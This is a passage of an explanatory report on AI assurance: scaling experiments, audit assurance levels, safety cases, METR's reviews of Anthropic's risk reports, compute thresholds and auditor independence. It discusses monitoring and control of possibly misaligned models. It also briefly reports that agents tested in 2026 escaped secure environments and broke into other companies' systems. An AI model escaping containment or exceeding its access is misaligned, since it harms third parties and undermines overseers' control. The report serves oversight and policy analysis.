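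Six sizes allow a correlation of about 0.89, which means two separate swaps between neighbours. Eight sizes, as in Pythia, allow about 0.74.

These thresholds are for a single test. Ten properties with three outcomes each make 30 tests, and one or two would pass by luck even if size had no effect. A simple correction divides the significance level of 0.05 by 30, which lowers it to 0.0017. With six sizes, even a perfect ranking fails this stricter test, because the probability of getting one by luck is 2/720, or 0.0028. Eight sizes can pass, but only with a correlation of about 0.95. The correction is somewhat too strict because the outcomes are related, but it shows why the researchers should name a few main outcomes before they start.

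More test files make each model's result more precise but don't add models. On 1,000 files, the first two agents in the example would fail about four times and one time, respectively, a difference that luck could easily produce. On 10,000 files, they would fail about 40 and 10 times. Repeating the training runs helps more, because each run produces a new model. Together, the runs show whether the trend holds for that recipe, but not whether it holds for another developer's.

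A result that misses the threshold is not evidence that size has no effect. With about 20 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. To conclude that checking does not take fewer resources as compute grows, researchers must rule out any reduction large enough to matter, such as 10 per cent for each tenfold increase, and choose that figure before seeing the data. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage but had no independent record of when, so they call all their results exploratory.

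### Which models allow this much control

In the full experiment, a researcher changes one part of a model's training recipe and repeats the training. Open-weight models such as Qwen3 don't come with enough information for this. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes them from "open-recipe" models, whose developers also release the data, or a way to reconstruct it, along with the code and detailed settings.

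Pythia is still the closest match for the size comparison. It has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and a second set trained on the same text with near-duplicates removed. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model and used the same number of tokens in every batch. But other settings vary along with size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00012 as the models grow, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, fewer than the 24 in the 410-million-parameter model.

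*Puro-2B* reports that the OLMo and OLMoE projects publish their data, code, checkpoints and training logs, and that SmolLM3 and Instella provide public data mixtures and reproducible settings. Researchers can't just add these models to Pythia to get more sizes, because other factors would change along with size. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) notes that family, size, data, data order and randomness all vary together across the four public runs it used from Pythia, Amber and OLMo 2.

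*Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides open post-training data and code, with a separate checkpoint for each stage. Researchers could measure how the compute needed for a guarantee changes from one stage to the next.

| Suite | Models | What stays fixed | Main gap for this experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight sizes, two versions of the data | Text, order, batch size and number of tokens within each version | No post-training; short inputs |
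| OLMo 2 runs in *Coupled Scaling* | 1 and 7 billion | The named data mixtures | Only two sizes |
| SwaFlow | Four sizes of noise-removing model, 150 million to 3 billion | Text, order and batch size | Ordinary language models at only three sizes |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two final models, with checkpoints for each stage | The earlier stages, when comparing later ones | Too few models for a trend in size |

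None of these suites supports the whole experiment. The cheapest option is probably to add identical post-training to all eight Pythia models. However, they were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 English words. A loan file with several months of bank statements wouldn't fit, so the tasks would have to be short. The smallest models might also fail nearly every task, leaving fewer useful sizes and weakening the statistics. A new suite would avoid both problems but cost more, and *Puro-2B* notes that even fully reproducible training is often too expensive for small research groups to repeat.

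### Would the results apply to the strongest models?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested open-weight models with up to about a trillion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion. A trend across the Pythia models could easily change direction between those two sizes. As a modest check, the researchers running the experiment can predict the 12-billion-parameter model's results from the smaller models before measuring them. If that prediction fails, they have little reason to trust a longer extrapolation.

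Open-weight models are much closer to the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. He adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

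Open models lag by different amounts on different tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at four months overall in May 2026 and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private figure may be more realistic.

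All these figures measure capability. A model that matches last summer's best closed model on a benchmark may still differ from it in how readable its reasoning is or how its developer trained it to behave. The models closest to the frontier also tend to be those whose training outsiders can't repeat. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists what a developer would have to disclose about its data, including the size, languages, subjects, and where others could get it. Without those details, outsiders can measure how a commercial model behaves but can't tell which part of its training caused that behavior.

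Researchers could therefore first use the controlled suite to test whether model size changes how much effort checking takes. They could then see whether the effect has the same direction in several large open-weight families, where it is harder to isolate size as the cause. If the two results agreed, the finding would be more believable for commercial models, though still not proven.

Only a frontier AI lab could run the controlled version at full scale, because it has the private data, the checkpoints from its largest runs and smaller models trained with the same recipe. It can give several copies of one frontier base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, and it can read the raw reasoning that its customers see only in summary. OpenAI ran a partial version when it compared how easily monitors could read its smaller and larger models. A stronger version would repeat each training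 run and have an outsider write the held-out tasks and keep them secret until the checker had submitted its forecasts.

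## What evidence do auditors and regulators accept?

The lender can't run that kind of experiment on a commercial agent, so it will probably have to rely on someone with more access to the agent. A seller may call its agent "independently tested" whether an outsider queried the agent over the internet for a week or a team spent a year inside the company reading its records.

### Four levels of assurance

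In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that would show buyers which of these they are getting. They define an audit as an outside check, using non-public information, of a developer's safety and security claims. The table gives their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with their January 2026 estimates of what each level would cost and when it would be feasible.

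| Level | Access | Auditors | What the audit can miss | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | One organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, sample logs, compute records, staff interviews | Accredited, with several sources of revenue and cooling-off periods for staff | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
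| AAL-3, high | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision for years | Several accredited firms that the developer does not pay | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, unannounced inspections | Separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million a year |

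The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on the developer's word. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the developer's claims and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the developer's tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for that party and borrowed its standard from arms control treaty verification. Strictly speaking, only AAL-4 provides verifiable trust, and it was infeasible in January 2026.

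The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of its contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for AI companies, so their employers could gain work from the proposal.

An audit also goes out of date. The paper recommends that every certificate specify the model version, the safety settings and how the developer deploys the system, and that it lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change, so a lender whose vendor updates the agent every month may not be able to tell whether the certificate is still valid.

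### What an auditor could do with more compute

The audit fees are small by the industry's standards. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 1 per cent as much as the $100 million training run for which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues priced their cryptographic proofs. Auditors also need compute to run their own tests and repeat the developer's. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of an audit, but think the savings may go into more extensive checking as the stakes rise.

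Suppose a developer lists 200 internal tests of its model and has misreported four of them. An auditor who reruns 20, chosen at random, has a 65 per cent chance of missing all four. Rerunning 100 cuts that to 6 per cent, so extra compute helps a great deal. But if the developer leaves those four tests off the list, rerunning every listed test won't reveal the omission.

Auditors can look for such omissions by accounting for all the compute that a developer used, but this requires great precision. Suppose the developer's machines could have carried out 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, and its declared work accounts for 97 per cent of them. The remaining 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations may be idle time, but they would be enough to train a very large model in secret. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the auditor has to account for at least 99 per cent of the capacity.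 The paper calls this accounting technically challenging and expects auditors at the lower levels to take the figures on trust.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The argument is needed to connect test results, logs and interviews to a conclusion. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

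The lender might want to establish that its agent can safely decide loans of up to £5,000 without a person.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What more compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the written rules on fewer than 1.5 files in 10,000 | 20,000 past files without a breach | More tests, and so a lower limit |
| New applicants resemble past ones | A comparison of recent and older applications | Very little |
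| Doctored payslips do not win approvals | Automated attacks | More attacks, though never every possible one |
| The seller runs the version that the lender tested | The seller's deployment records | Nothing without access to the records |

The main claim needs all four. If the lender is 95 per cent sure of each one and its doubts are independent, it can be only 81 per cent sure that they all hold. Laying the argument out like this at least shows which doubt to work on first.

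The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. It makes eight main claims, among them that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The latter claim draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training and an assessment of the current models. Some claims back up others. For example, a later one is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the argument, and the report includes its review. A developer can produce as many such reviews as it likes, but a sceptical reader has little reason to be reassured by them.

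Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet mature enough for auditing such arguments. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it.

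### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

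METR's best guess was that the "low" risk rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

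Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires the auditor to test the system for AAL-1, so the review falls short of that level. Even so, the reviewers found serious weaknesses by reading the internal report carefully, using almost no compute.

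In May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

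Access improved in October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. So although METR had much better evidence than before, everyone else had to trust METR's account of more of it.

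### Assurance that expires as models improve

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, scaling it further removes the reason to trust it. In a simple calculation, the risk of a catastrophe is *m* × *c* × *s*, where *m* is the chance that the model is severely misaligned, *c* is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and *s* is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

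Suppose *m* is 10 per cent, *c* is 1 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent. The risk is then 0.05 per cent. If a more capable model raises *c* to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5 per cent. To return it to 0.05 per cent, the developer would need safeguards that fail 1 per cent of the time instead of half the time. Under the 3/*n* rule, the developer would have to show that the safeguards stopped all of about 300 realistic attempts by a misaligned model. These numbers are invented, but METR's reasoning has the same structure, because its agreement depended mostly on a low value of *c*.

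That value is unlikely to stay low for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long tasks, mostly in software, can be before a model fails at them half the time. They measured length in the hours a skilled person would need. METR estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. The researchers add that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which weakens the evidence for *c* as more comes to depend on it. On 5 November, about one doubling period after 15 July, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

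In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure environments and broke into other companies' systems (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the company's own incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, as signs of growing risk. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME).

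Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused so that safety, alignment and monitoring could keep up with capability. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that this takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored.

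So a developer can use compute to lower *s*. Some of the online commenters Liu cites asked what users could check to confirm that the new safeguards were good enough, and others suspected marketing. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned, but when to resume was its own decision.

### Certifying what happens in use

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that evaluators mostly measure outputs when they should measure outcomes. Outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, are results that a tester can record before release. Outcomes are the effects on people once a system is in use, so they also depend on who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision. The paper, published in July by the Digital Trust Council, calls for independent certificates based on outcomes. Certification would require evidence that a system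 does some good as well as evidence that it avoids harm.

Part of the case comes from George Akerlof's economic argument about a "market for lemons". Suppose half of all loan agents are worth $200,000 to a lender and half are worth $100,000, and lenders can't tell which is which. They will pay at most $150,000 for any agent. If a good agent costs $170,000 to build, its developer loses money and leaves the market, and only the bad agents remain. A credible certificate would let the good developer charge more. Publishing its own safety findings may not help, because nobody has verified them, and a frank list of weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs something to use against it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but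 only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

The argument for measuring outcomes is persuasive, but the evidence would arrive slowly. If the lender's loans run for three years and the seller updates the agent every month, the seller will have released 36 newer versions by the time the first version's loans have all matured. Compute can't speed this up. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it approves a random few of them and accepts the losses. A certificate of outcomes would therefore mostly describe agents that are no longer in use. Buyers could still use it to see which sellers have a good record, and it would reveal harms that nobody had tested for before release.

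### What the law requires

American states began by requiring documents from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are normal for company accounts, but at the rate of AI progress METR has measured, the length of the tasks that models can do would grow about tenfold between audits.

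Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter for evidence because a provider that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty, whereas a company that has invited an evaluator in can usually withdraw its access.

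### Compute thresholds

Several of these laws use training compute to decide who has duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

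Legislators treat compute as a sign of possible danger in these laws. They assume that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model could do more harm, so its developer should have to prove more. They don't count crossing the threshold as evidence that a model is trustworthy, and a model below it can still be unsafe. The laws are compatible with either view of scaling, since a larger model could be both more dangerous and easier to check.

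Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it more easily than they can verify what a model will do, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board pointed out. But it is a less reliable measure of risk. Estimates cited by Forethought suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations will need only 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later, and a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it used to catch. Meanwhile, if developers' compute grows fourfold a year, a developer whose training runs use a tenth of the threshold today will exceed it within 20 months, even if such models are commonplace by then.

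Training compute also leaves out inference compute, which can let a smaller model nearly match a larger one. Models trained with very little compute can still harm individuals. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, nearly 500 times less than the EU's threshold, and a lender could use a far smaller model to unfairly refuse loans to thousands of people. Other rules, such as those on lending and discrimination, have to cover that case.

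The AI Act allows for some of these problems. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. Regulators can therefore use the threshold as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine.

### Access, independence and liability

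Regulators or buyers who know where to look still need access to the evidence. Even with unlimited compute, an auditor can't interview staff or read internal incident reports without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, where an auditor who is refused access without good reason draws a conclusion unfavourable to the company. The lender could do the same with a seller that won't show its deployment records.

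Independence is harder to arrange, because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked at the companies they would audit or own shares in them. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence, but an AI auditor may struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

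Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports wider doubts about evaluators who share investors and funders with the industry. METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts somewhat in its favour but doesn't answer the objection about authority, which only a law or a binding contract could settle.

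Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking, and some of the people who told Mills that AI can be made safe were relying on liability. But a developer that could be sued over a known weakness may prefer not to write it down. Companies are also held liable only after the harm is done, which is too late in a catastrophe, and they can't pay more than they have.

Charging the seller for each breach can work well for ordinary failures, and the lender can write the charge into the contract. Suppose the seller claims that its agent breaks the lender's rules once in 10,000 applications, and the lender asks for £500 for each breach its own checking program finds. At 10,000 applications a day, the seller can expect to pay about £500 a day if its claim is true, and about £50,000 if the real rate is one in 100. A seller that knows its agent is that bad will refuse the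 clause or raise its price, and either response gives the lender information about the agent that it could not get from the 98 per cent result on the test files.
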